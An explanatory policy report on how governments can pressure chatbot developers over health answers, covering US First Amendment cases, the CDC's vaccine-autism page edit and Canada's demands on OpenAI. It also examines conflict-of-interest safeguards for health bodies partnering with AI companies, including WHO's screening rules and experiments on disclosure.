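### Persuasion and coercion in US law

US officials may argue with a company as forcefully as they like, but the First Amendment, which protects free speech, forbids them to coerce the company into suppressing someone else's views. In two cases in 2024, the Supreme Court considered where persuasion becomes coercion.

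In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, accused New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of using insurers to punish it for its views. Some of the insurance the NRA offered its members broke New York law, and Vullo was entitled to act against those policies. The NRA alleged that she went further in February 2018 by telling Lloyd's of London in a private meeting that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's allegedly agreed.

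The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences, but no single factor is decisive. A threat need not be explicit, and an offer to overlook other violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute.

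The Supreme Court did not decide whether Vullo could avoid paying damages. In July 2025 a federal appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages claims unless the law was already clear when they acted. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes the judges' reason, a "markedly attenuated link" between lawful enforcement against another business and harm to the NRA's speech. In February 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

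The National Rifle Association's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that the appeals court had read earlier law as clearly covering only pressure on businesses that carry speech, such as book distributors. If so, an official who pressured a chatbot developer might find it harder to claim immunity, because a chatbot is more like a book distributor than an insurer is.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concerned a much larger set of contacts, between federal officials and social media companies. Some White House messages about COVID-19 posts were aggressive. One official, unhappy with what Facebook was disclosing about vaccine misinformation, wrote that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it."

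The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, had a more cooperative relationship with the companies. Facebook asked it for reliable information in early 2020. The CDC later met with several platforms and sent them examples of misleading posts, and the platforms often asked it to check claims. In November 2021 Facebook worked with the CDC to expand the list of false claims it removed, adding the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine was unsafe for children.

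Two states and five social media users sued. The justices ruled six to three that none of them had standing, which here required a likely future injury that the officials would cause and a court order could prevent. The platforms had begun restricting the users' COVID-19 posts before the contacts at issue, and had sometimes answered officials' complaints by saying that a post broke no rule. Most of the contacts had stopped by 2022.

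The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether any of the contacts were unlawful. The appeals court had found that the CDC "significantly encouraged" the platforms' decisions without coercing them, and had treated that as enough to violate the First Amendment. The justices did not say whether this was the right standard. It is still unclear when close cooperation without a threat becomes unlawful, and that is the kind of relationship a health agency and a chatbot developer are most likely to have.

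A chatbot user would probably find it even harder to sue, because they can't see the answer the chatbot would have given without a government request, whereas people can often tell when a platform has deleted their post. The justices also rejected the argument that social media users could sue simply because they wanted to read what others had posted. The developer could go to court, but it may not want to sue its regulator or a large customer.

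| Request to a developer | Likely position after the two cases |
|---|---|
| A health agency publishes its evidence and asks all developers to correct an answer | Lawful persuasion |
| An agency privately points out wrong answers and leaves the decision to the developer | Probably lawful persuasion |
| An agency helps to write the list of claims a chatbot must reject | Unclear, because the justices did not reach this question in *Murthy* |
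| A regulator offers to overlook privacy violations if the chatbot stops mentioning a treatment | Coercion, on the reasoning in *Vullo* |
| A ministry hints that a contract depends on what the chatbot tells the public | Unclear, because *Vullo* concerned enforcement and not contracts |

### The 2026 settlement

The *Murthy* lawsuit continued in a lower court as *Missouri v. Biden* until the Trump administration settled it in March 2026. The administration already agreed with much of the complaint, and two of the original plaintiffs had joined the administration, one as director of the National Institutes of Health. The judge accepted the settlement on 25 March, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

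The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the CDC, the Surgeon General and a federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish social media companies for refusing to remove or play down protected speech. It also bars them from directing or vetoing the companies' decisions about content. The agencies can still criticise posts publicly and send companies information that the companies are "free to use as they wish". The terms last ten years.

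The settlement protects only what the plaintiffs themselves post on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, so it does not cover chatbots. If an agency breaks the terms, the court can do little more than order it to withdraw the offending statement. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* argued that the plaintiffs had clearly lost at the Supreme Court and that a friendly government had then manufactured a win. The Washington Post's editorial board was more positive and thought future litigants could use the agreement against the government, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Because the two sides settled, no court had to answer the questions left open in 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) settled a similar case, *Berenson v. Biden*, in May.

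### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

A government can also change what chatbots say by editing a web page they use as a source, without contacting a developer. Until 19 November 2025, a CDC page stated that studies had shown "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", as quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. That evening the agency replaced this with "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* (2025) described the edit as advancing a campaign by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

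The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" on its autism webpage but added an asterisk. According to *RFK Jr.’s CDC fills its autism webpage with anti-vaxxer talking points*, the agency explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. A chatbot that retrieved the page would get a correct heading, kept for a political reason, above text that contradicted it.

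The new sentence is hard to refute because no study can prove that a risk is exactly zero, only that any effect is smaller than the study could detect. The wording was still there in July 2026, when Pezzulo (2026) pointed out in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* that the same reasoning could prevent almost any absurd claim from being ruled out.

Doctors, vaccine experts and paediatricians condemned the change, Good Morning America reported. Bill Cassidy, the Republican senator and doctor who chaired the committee, also objected, and complained that the government appeared to have cancelled hundreds of millions of dollars of research on the genetics of autism. Several doctors told CIDRAP News that people could no longer trust the CDC. But one expert who spoke to The Transmitter thought most of the agency's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful.

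The government has not produced evidence to justify the edit. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, August 2026) reported that Kennedy's research had not yet found a link to autism, even as officials worked to carry out a presidential order on childhood vaccines.

There is little evidence on how chatbots handled the conflict. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong. A single round of questions can't show whether the CDC's edit changed any answers. Researchers could find out by asking a chatbot the same question many times with the old page, with the new page and with neither, then comparing the answers.

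### Which source a chatbot should follow

The simplest rule for a developer is to follow the national health agency. This usually works well, because the agency knows which vaccines the country offers, which medicines are on sale and whom to call in an emergency. It also keeps companies from settling public health questions themselves, as Apple and Google did with contact tracing. But a politician who controls the agency would also control the chatbot's answers. Parents in Detroit and across the river in Windsor, Ontario, could get different answers about autism, although the evidence is the same in both cities. The ruling in *Vullo* would not help, because an official who edits a web page hasn't threatened anyone.

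A developer could instead rely on a wider set of scientific bodies, such as WHO, paediatric associations and other countries' health agencies. One government would find it much harder to change the advice of all of them, and a chatbot that followed them would not have needed to change its answer after the CDC's edit. But the developer has to choose the bodies, and could favour those whose advice suits its business. Their agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems if they rely on the same studies or experts. The bodies may have conflicts of interest too. WHO had to withdraw its opioid guidelines in 2019 amid concerns about its experts' ties to industry.

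Majority opinion can also be wrong or leave out reasonable objections. Three of the plaintiffs in *Murthy* were doctors who had questioned COVID-19 policies, including lockdowns and vaccine mandates. A chatbot that only repeated the majority view would have given users little idea of what such critics argued.

The chatbot could help with this by explaining that the CDC had changed its wording, that other medical bodies rejected the change, and why. Users who later found the CDC's page would then be less likely to think the chatbot had hidden something from them. The main danger is that if the chatbot gave both sides equal space, people who were unsure might conclude that scientists were evenly divided. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63 percent of US adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was proven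 to cause autism, and that most people are uncertain about such claims. Explaining the dispute could also waste time in an emergency, such as when someone has taken an overdose and needs to know whom to call.

The best source probably depends on the question. The national agency is the natural source for a vaccination schedule or a list of helplines, though the developer should still check why a helpline has disappeared from the list. On whether vaccines cause autism, the chatbot should start with what the research shows and then mention that the agency disagrees. When an agency suddenly changes its position, the developer can look for new evidence behind the change. Judging each page separately would also let a chatbot keep using the CDC's accurate pages.

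Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to match its confidence to evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This offers some protection when a government changes health guidance for political reasons. But it relies on the judgment of the model and the company that trained it, and users can't easily check that judgment.

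### Canada's demands after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Governments can also press a developer to change how it handles dangerous conversations. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its software flagged the account and people reviewed it. The company didn't tell the police at the time because it saw no credible and imminent plan.

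Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and The Logic reported that the government was threatening legislation unless the company made changes. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. O'Leary promised to keep strengthening the company's rules for alerting the police, set up a direct contact for Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return (the shooter had used a second account), and direct more users in distress to local helplines. O'Leary also wrote that the company would have reported the shooter's first account under its newer rules.

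Solomon replied that OpenAI had given no detailed plan, and he did not rule out new legislation (Global News, 2026). The minister then met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who confirmed that the company was reviewing cases it had flagged earlier. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* reported that OpenAI also agreed to consider how Canadian experts on privacy, mental health and policing could help review high-risk cases. Solomon planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that Altman's promises closely resembled those in the letter.

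The ministers had a strong reason to act, and they did not ask for ChatGPT to favour a political view. A public threat of legislation is also much easier to defend than a private offer like the one Vullo allegedly made, because parliament would have to debate the law. The letter is public, and O'Leary wrote in it that the ministers had requested the police contact.

Health officials seem to have had little part in the exchange. O'Leary addressed or copied the letter to the ministers responsible for AI, public safety, justice and culture, but not to a health minister. More flexible rules for calling the police might prevent a murder, but they might also send officers to people who would never have hurt anyone. Users who don't know what OpenAI would report to the police may stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The letter includes no estimate of how many more people OpenAI would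 report.

Some Canadian experts want these decisions made by law. Owen and Hayes argue in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the government should immediately bring consumer chatbots under a revised version of the proposed act. CIPPIC, a legal clinic, warns that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. A law could publicly set the threshold for reporting to police and let people challenge it in court, which they can't easily do with a company's promise to a minister.

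### Safeguards against political pressure

The record in *Murthy* ran to more than 26,000 pages, but the lower courts made no specific findings about what had caused any particular platform decision. Political pressure would be much easier to trace if health bodies sent each request to a developer in writing and the developer published it with the date, the office that sent it and what the company did in response. If a medicine turned out to be contaminated, the developer could act at once and publish the request a few days later. It could leave out personal information and any detail that might help someone harm themselves.

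Agencies should also state the evidence for each request. If an agency wants chatbots to stop recommending a drug after a new trial, it can name the trial so that outside doctors can read it. An agency with no new evidence would have to admit that or make a claim that others could check.

Officials who ask for changes to a chatbot's answers should have no say over the developer's contracts or investigations of it. They should also tell the developer that they will not reward or punish it for its response. When US cybersecurity officials forwarded reports of election misinformation to platforms, they typically stated that they would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", based on what the companies decided. A developer may not believe such a statement if the same government is about to fine it, so the officials making requests must actually have no influence over such decisions.

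Someone other than the developer also needs a way to challenge a request, because the developer may prefer to agree quietly. An independent panel could hear objections from medical associations, helplines and users, ask the health body for its evidence, and publish an opinion within a month. The panel wouldn't need the power to overrule anyone, because a developer that kept a bad answer after a critical opinion would have to defend it publicly.

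Officials could become more reluctant to send useful warnings if their messages were published, since any email might become a news story. But private contact also has drawbacks, and the contacts made in 2021 led to four years of litigation.

A log of requests also would not show edits to an official web page, because these involve no request to the developer. The developer could publish a list of the official sources it relies on, monitor them for changes on disputed subjects, and record when a change alters the chatbot's answers. These safeguards work best where courts and journalists are independent. Elsewhere, publishing a government's request could endanger the developer's local staff, and the company may have to choose between obeying and leaving the country.

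## Deciding whether to partner: screening rules and refusals

A health body can avoid some conflicts of interest by checking a company before accepting anything from it, and by refusing offers that fail the check. In *Public-Private Partnerships With Unhealthy Commodity Industries*, Chiara Rinaldi argued that health bodies should assess conflicts before any engagement, whether a formal partnership, a donation or informal dialogue. Officials can become committed to a partner long before they sign anything. In the US alcohol trial, staff seem to have slanted their case for the research while they were still asking the industry for money.

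Rinaldi drew on an analysis of what companies and other groups wanted from a United Nations declaration on non-communicable diseases. Companies opposed rules that would hurt their business, such as taxes on sugary drinks, but an association of drug companies supported those taxes. A health body therefore needs to know how a company's business relates to the particular question, as well as what the company sells.

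### How WHO screens a partner

The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) is a single set of rules, agreed by WHO's member states, for working with companies, nonprofits, foundations and universities. It applies to free services as well as money. WHO must carry out due diligence on the organisation, including its funders, its legal and ethical record, and what it expects in return. WHO must also do a risk assessment of the specific proposal, including whether the organisation could gain undue influence, an endorsement or an advantage over competitors.

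WHO's staff manual sets out who does what.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| The technical unit that wants the partnership | Decides whether the work fits WHO's priorities, collects documents on the company's board, funders and owners, gets a signed statement about tobacco and arms ties, and writes a proposal |
| A staff member responsible for the framework (the "focal point") | Makes a simplified check, or refers a high-risk proposal to specialists |
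| The specialist due diligence unit | Makes a full check and recommends acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or refusal |
| The manager of the technical unit | Makes the final decision |
| WHO's Executive Board | Reviews an annual report on how the system is working |

A proposal counts as high-risk if, for example, it raises a conflict of interest or involves setting standards. TWN, an advocacy group that follows UN negotiations, criticised a draft of the framework for letting technical units decide for themselves whether a proposal was low-risk. Member states adopted that rule anyway, but under the current manual the focal point makes the simplified check.

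The manager who decides still runs the unit that proposed the partnership. This makes some sense because that manager understands the work and is responsible for the results. But a manager whose programme is short of money has a secondary interest in saying yes, and the specialists can only advise. The formal check also begins after "exploratory discussions" with the company, the stage at which the US alcohol trial went wrong.

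The manager has no discretion over some limits. WHO does not work with the tobacco or arms industries, or with organisations that further the tobacco industry's interests. It takes no staff on loan from companies and does not let them use its name or emblem in advertising. A company may not fund WHO's work on policies and standards or donate services to it. A company also may not supply so much of a programme's money that the programme couldn't continue without it. It may not fund a project if it has a direct commercial interest in the outcome, with narrow exceptions for medical research.

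Under these rules, an AI developer could not pay for a WHO guideline on crisis responses or donate the software used to write it. It could send WHO evidence, which WHO would analyse independently and publish where possible. WHO could also give the developer technical advice, since the framework lets it help manufacturers meet specifications WHO has already written, provided it offers the same help to every company known to be interested.

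The framework does not cover ordinary purchases, even though a health body can come to rely on software it buys. If WHO bought access to the OpenAI model behind its chatbot S.A.R.A.H., its procurement rules would have applied instead.

### How well the framework has worked

In 2019, WHO commissioned an evaluation of how staff applied the framework, not whether its rules were right. PHM's *Engagement with NSAs*, notes by a network of health activists, reports that the evaluators called the framework a significant accomplishment but found that staff were applying it in an "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic manner". The evaluators blamed a lack of resources, among other things. WHO (2019) had acknowledged that finding the money and staff for systematic checks remained an issue.

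*Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes* (Leung and Casswell, 2021) examined how WHO applied the framework when it asked for comments on alcohol policy. Organisations with known links to the alcohol industry made 43 of the 189 submissions to online consultation in 2019 and 63 of the 251 in 2020. WHO published the organisations' declared interests in 2019 but not in 2020. When it held an online meeting with alcohol companies in 2021, it published the agenda but no minutes or list of participants.

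Organisations with tobacco ties also took part, despite the ban. The brewer AB InBev, in which the tobacco company Altria owned a 10 percent share, contributed to both consultations. Another 21 submissions in 2020 came from think tanks in the Atlas Network, which had recently received money from British American Tobacco. WHO did not ask contributors about tobacco ties until July 2021.

WHO could not enforce its clearest ban without asking who had tobacco ties, but some of this is less serious than it sounds. Commenting in an open consultation is very different from being a partner, and a 10 percent shareholding does not make a brewer a tobacco company. Leung and Casswell did not test whether the submissions changed WHO's policy. They also relied on public documents and did not interview WHO staff, who may have made unpublished checks.

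Money can also reach WHO indirectly. Rinaldi noted that the WHO Foundation, a separate charity that raises money for WHO's work, had caused controversy by accepting donations from makers of harmful products. The NCD Alliance, a coalition that campaigns on non-communicable diseases, expressed concern in its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026) about a growing number of proposals involving companies. It urged WHO to apply the framework fully despite WHO's financial problems.

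Neither the 2019 evaluation nor the alcohol study covered AI developers. The framework has no special rule for them, so WHO would treat them like other companies unless it decided that their activities were harming health and warranted "particular caution". Campaigners doubt that this category offers much protection. *Engagement with non-State actors* (2024), by IBFAN, a network that monitors baby food companies, described WHO's approach as strong on tobacco but often failing to address other harmful industries.

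### The ban on tobacco companies

National governments have a similar rule in Article 5.3 of WHO's tobacco treaty, which requires countries that have joined to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. Leung and Casswell quote the reason for the rule, a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health policy. They interpret the treaty as ruling out partnerships between governments and the industry.

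A ban like this is easier to apply than a case-by-case check because officials don't have to judge whether a particular offer is sincere or useful. But they still need to trace who owns and funds the organisations they meet, which WHO failed to do in its alcohol consultations. Compliance is especially difficult where the state owns a cigarette company, as in China.

The effect of Article 5.3 is also hard to measure. The same treaty calls for higher tobacco taxes and bans on advertising, which could explain a fall in smoking after a country joins. The case for banning partnerships with the tobacco industry rests mainly on the industry's record and on how little a health ministry loses by refusing its help.

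### Should health bodies exclude companies whose products can harm?

Some researchers want health bodies to keep other industries at a distance too. Parker and colleagues advised against partnerships with companies whose business competes with the health aim. *The perils of partnership* (Marks, 2019) goes further, arguing that governments should normally keep all companies at arm's length, with "separation, not collaboration".

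Rodwin (2020) argued in *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest* that weighing benefits against risks may not be enough. Rodwin, a law professor who had advised WHO on the subject, was criticising a draft WHO guide for governments deciding whether to work with food companies and other outside groups on nutrition. Under the draft, a government would go ahead if the expected benefits exceeded the risks. A conflict of interest would be only one of those risks, so a large enough promised benefit could outweigh even a severe conflict.

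Rodwin proposed that governments presume against any partner with a significant conflict of interest and look for another way to reach the same goal, making exceptions only on limited grounds. Under WHO's earlier policy on global health partnerships, a conflict of interest can rule out a partnership even after its benefits have been judged to exceed its risks.

A shared goal can also be misleading. Companies that make vitamin supplements want to reduce vitamin deficiency, as governments do, but by selling supplements, whereas a government should also try to improve people's diets. An AI developer and a suicide prevention agency may both want better crisis replies but disagree about whether a lonely teenager should spend four hours a night with the chatbot.

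According to Parker and colleagues, Iliff and Jha object that excluding companies with harmful products would leave almost no partners, and propose that health bodies instead judge every proposed partnership by clear criteria set in advance. Officials would then not have to divide all companies into harmful and harmless, which is difficult when a supermarket sells both fruit and whisky. Published criteria would also let outsiders check whether officials had treated similar companies alike.

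WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has defended talks with food companies on similar grounds. Health Policy Watch reported his view that such talks let officials criticise companies directly, learn how they operate and find areas where they can cooperate. He excluded tobacco companies, with which he saw nothing to discuss.

The criteria would have to cover institutional conflicts of interest as well as individual ones. *“Conflicted” Conceptions of Conflict of Interest* reports that when WHO asked for comments on its draft nutrition guide, companies tended to define conflict of interest as a problem of individuals, while most governments, nonprofits and academics defined it as a problem of institutions. Under the companies' definition, a health body could depend on a developer for half its budget and still pass the screening, as long as no official owned shares in the developer.

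A complete ban on partnerships with AI developers seems too strict. A suicide prevention agency that refused all contact could still publish guidance, but it would lose the chance to explain that guidance to the developer's engineers or hear why a recommendation might not work. A simple comparison of benefits and risks seems too lenient, because it would nearly always favour the partnership. Officials can count the extra calls that a grant pays for, but they may not notice their own growing reluctance to criticise the company that gave it.

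A better approach would be to consider any developer under published criteria but refuse some arrangements whatever the benefit. Lee (2011) asked in *Deal Breakers* whether certain functions, as well as certain companies, should be "off limits" to business. Setting policy is a strong candidate. A developer could receive advice and submit evidence without helping to decide what the health body recommends. The health body would also need to take more care over advice that could lose the developer users.

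Supporters of exclusion could reply that a company would then cooperate on easy topics and use the partnership to look responsible, much as soft drink companies promoted exercise. The health body can reduce this risk by choosing the topics itself and publishing its advice on the difficult ones whether or not a developer asks for it.

### The decision in the invented case

In the invented case, the suicide prevention office must decide whether to advise the AI developer on crisis referrals, and whether to accept the company's free software licences, helpline grant and summary data on users.

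*Public-private partnerships with large corporations* (Galea and McKee, 2014) proposes five tests for governments considering such partnerships, and the office can start with these. It may find that nobody outside the company has audited the company's charitable work.

| Test | The developer's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do its main products improve health or damage it? | The chatbot can do both, and the developer has no evidence on the overall effect | Not shown |
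| Does it follow its own policies in its workplaces? | It gives good support to staff who read conversations about suicide, but this reveals little about the chatbot | Pass |
| Does anyone independent audit its social responsibility work? | No | Fail |
| Does it contribute to common resources, or to narrow programmes of its choice? | It chose a helpline run under the office whose advice it wants | Fail |
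| Does it help carry out policy without helping to make it? | It has asked for advice and not for a role in writing guidance | Pass, if the agreement keeps it that way |

Galea and McKee put the burden of proof on the company when people dispute whether its product is healthy. The developer has not met that burden, so the office should not enter a full partnership. But giving the developer technical advice could make the chatbot safer without requiring the office to accept anything in return.

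The office's clinicians write the proposal because they know what the advice would involve. An official from another part of the health ministry checks the company, and the office's board makes the decision. The director, who has to find money for the helpline, does not vote. This avoids the weakness in WHO's procedure, where the manager who wants the partnership also approves it. The board decides as follows:

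1. The office will advise the developer on which signs should trigger a crisis referral, how early it should appear and how to word it. It will offer the same advice to every developer whose chatbot is available in the country, and publish it.
2. The office will choose what else to cover, including long sessions. A developer may say that it follows the advice only if it follows all of it.
3. The developer may submit evidence but will take no part in writing or approving the office's guidance, or in choosing the people who do.
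4. The office declines the licences and the grant. It will accept the summary data only if it is free to publish them.
5. The office will not advise any company that the office or the health ministry is investigating.

The second term follows a WHO rule that companies promoting WHO standards must commit to them in full. A developer could still adopt the referral advice and ignore the advice on long sessions, which would be better than adopting neither, but it couldn't advertise that it follows the office's guidance.

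Declining the grant could harm callers, some of whom may wait longer for an answer. The board might reconsider if the money could reach the helpline through a fund that neither the developer nor the office's advisers controlled. The licences are easier to refuse because the office can buy software from its own budget.

Suppose that a second developer asks for the same advice while the health ministry is investigating whether the developer's chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The board refuses, without implying that the company is guilty, because clinicians who had spent months working with the company might find it harder to give evidence against it, and the company could cite their help in its defence.

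This company's users may need safer replies more urgently than anyone else. Even if the board refuses to partner, the company can follow the published advice, and the ministry can press for immediate changes as part of its investigation. A minister could abuse the rule by opening an investigation to shut out a company that had refused a political request, so the ministry should publish the legal grounds for each investigation. The board should also review its refusal every six months so that a stalled inquiry does not become a permanent ban.

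## Disclosure and separate funding

The office in the invented case could turn down the developer's grant, but many helplines need the money. A health body that accepts such a grant usually promises disclosure, which means telling the people who rely on its advice who paid. Disclosure is popular partly because nobody has to give anything up. A stronger remedy is to take control of the money away from the companies, for example by making them pay a compulsory levy into an independent fund.

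### What disclosure is meant to do

Disclosing a conflict of interest could help because people can then give the advice less weight, and because an adviser who would be embarrassed to disclose a payment may refuse it. But people can only adjust for a conflict if they can judge how far it has swayed the advice. If a helpline discloses that an AI developer gave it $200,000, a father reading its advice about chatbots can't tell whether that advice is too lenient, or by how much.

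Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people manage this adjustment. They randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. The advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value.

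An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess off by more than $5. Some advisers were on the same pay scale as their estimators. The rest earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. For half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type below the suggestion disclosed to the estimator how the adviser was paid. The table shows the averages per jar from Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

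| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, high or low | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

With disclosure, conflicted advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than before, so they made bigger errors. They also earned about a fifth less, while their advisers earned about a quarter more. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

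The jars were a flawed test because students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, though individual guesses were less accurate. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, but conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, and in the right direction, but they still earned less when they knew about the conflict.

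Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, or because they feel less guilty once they have given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments in which participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. Some advisers toned down their advice after disclosure, but most of those who changed it exaggerated more.

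### Pressure to follow the advice

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. Die A was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92 percent of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers would win their own roll only if the other person chose die B. When these advisers recommended B, 52 percent of people followed the advice if the conflict of interest was not disclosed, and 81 percent did if it was.

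People who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it. They didn't want to seem unhelpful or appear to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. Something similar could happen if a developer's engineer tells a helpline's clinicians at a meeting that shorter sessions would lose the company subscribers. The clinicians may appreciate the honesty but then find it awkward to recommend shorter sessions.

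People were less likely to follow the bad advice if they chose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. A second opinion also helped, but only when the conflicted advice was clearly biased and listeners got both opinions at once and knew which adviser had a conflict. Bias in advice about suicide is rarely that clear, since good clinicians often disagree. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argued that experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

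These experiments involved small sums, and none involved a health body, whose clinicians have professional standards and more time to check what they hear. Evidence from medical practice is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, but these included cheap generic versions, so it isn't clear that patients benefited. After a US federal law made drug companies disclose payments to doctors, average payments barely changed, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

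Disclosure may do more good by changing what organisations are willing to accept. The terms Crisis Text Line sent to texters had not changed its data-sharing with Loris, but it ended the arrangement within days of a press report. For this to work, outsiders need details they can check, and many disclosure rules don't require them. Daou and colleagues found that of 155 public health journals with a policy on reporting research funding, only 18 asked whether a nonprofit funder had received money from companies, and none asked for the amount. None of the journals that required authors to declare conflicts described how it would verify the answers.

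### Rules for advisers

Stronger rules keep a conflicted adviser out of the decision or remove the conflict. Recusal means an adviser with a stake in a question takes no part in deciding it. Recusal suits a single vote better than months of joint work, because an adviser may have shaped the options long before stepping aside. It also does little about institutional conflicts, which can affect a helpline's whole staff.

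A health body can also ban its advisers from owning shares in AI developers or taking their money. An adviser may still hope to work for a developer later, so some organisations add a cooling-off period, during which a former adviser may not work for the company. However, some of the few suitable clinicians may refuse to advise on these terms.

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates committees of outsiders that advise federal agencies. A committee's members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. The agency must normally announce meetings in advance, open them to the public, keep minutes and release the committee's papers, though it can close a meeting to protect information such as trade secrets.

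A balanced committee can include people from industry, so balance doesn't guarantee independence. Federal ethics law generally bars advisers who count as government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless the agency grants a waiver. Members whom an agency appoints to represent an industry don't count as employees, so that law doesn't cover them. Smaller working groups can often meet in private if they report to the full committee.

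None of these rules automatically applies to a council that a company appoints for itself, such as OpenAI's council on well-being. The company can adopt recusal or a ban on shareholding, but it can later drop them. Even if a federal agency consulted the council, the 1972 act probably wouldn't apply. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover a bar association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about candidates for judgeships. But a health body controls its own panels and can refuse a vote to anyone who sits on a developer's council.

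### Gambling donations in Britain

Britain has recently replaced voluntary funding from the gambling industry with a levy. Companies previously had to contribute each year to research, education or treatment, but they could decide how much. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that from 2018 was the main body commissioning this work.

The NHS in England stopped taking GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics in April 2022. Murdoch (2022), the NHS's mental health director, wrote to the charity that patients had expressed concern about using services "paid for directly by industry", and that clinicians saw a conflict of interest. The letter also thanked GambleAware for helping the NHS open services faster. NHS clinics received only £1.2 million of the £16 million that the gambling industry gave the charity between April and December 2021, according to BBC News' *NHS stops taking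 gambling funds to treat addiction*.

Other critics thought the money affected GambleAware's message. *Charity Commission opens investigation into GambleAware* (2024) describes a 2024 complaint to the charity regulator, supported by the Good Law Project, from a woman whose husband had died by suicide and a gambling reform campaigner. They argued that GambleAware had adopted the industry's framing of the problem, and objected to its emphasis on gamblers' self-restraint rather than companies' tactics.

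The regulator closed the case that July, after giving the trustees advice. Civil Society's *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware’s independence and closes case* (2024) reported that the regulator was satisfied that GambleAware had taken appropriate steps to stay independent and that its funding did not affect its decisions. In SBC News' *GambleAware defends legacy against inaccuracies of Select Committee* (2025), GambleAware's chief executive, Zoë Osmond, said that no trustee had a connection to the industry and that companies had no input into the charity's research or campaigns. GambleAware had long called for a compulsory levy. It also wanted a ban on gambling marketing at sports events, which would have cost its donors money. By the time of Osmond's letter, however, the levy had already begun and the charity had less to fear from offending them.

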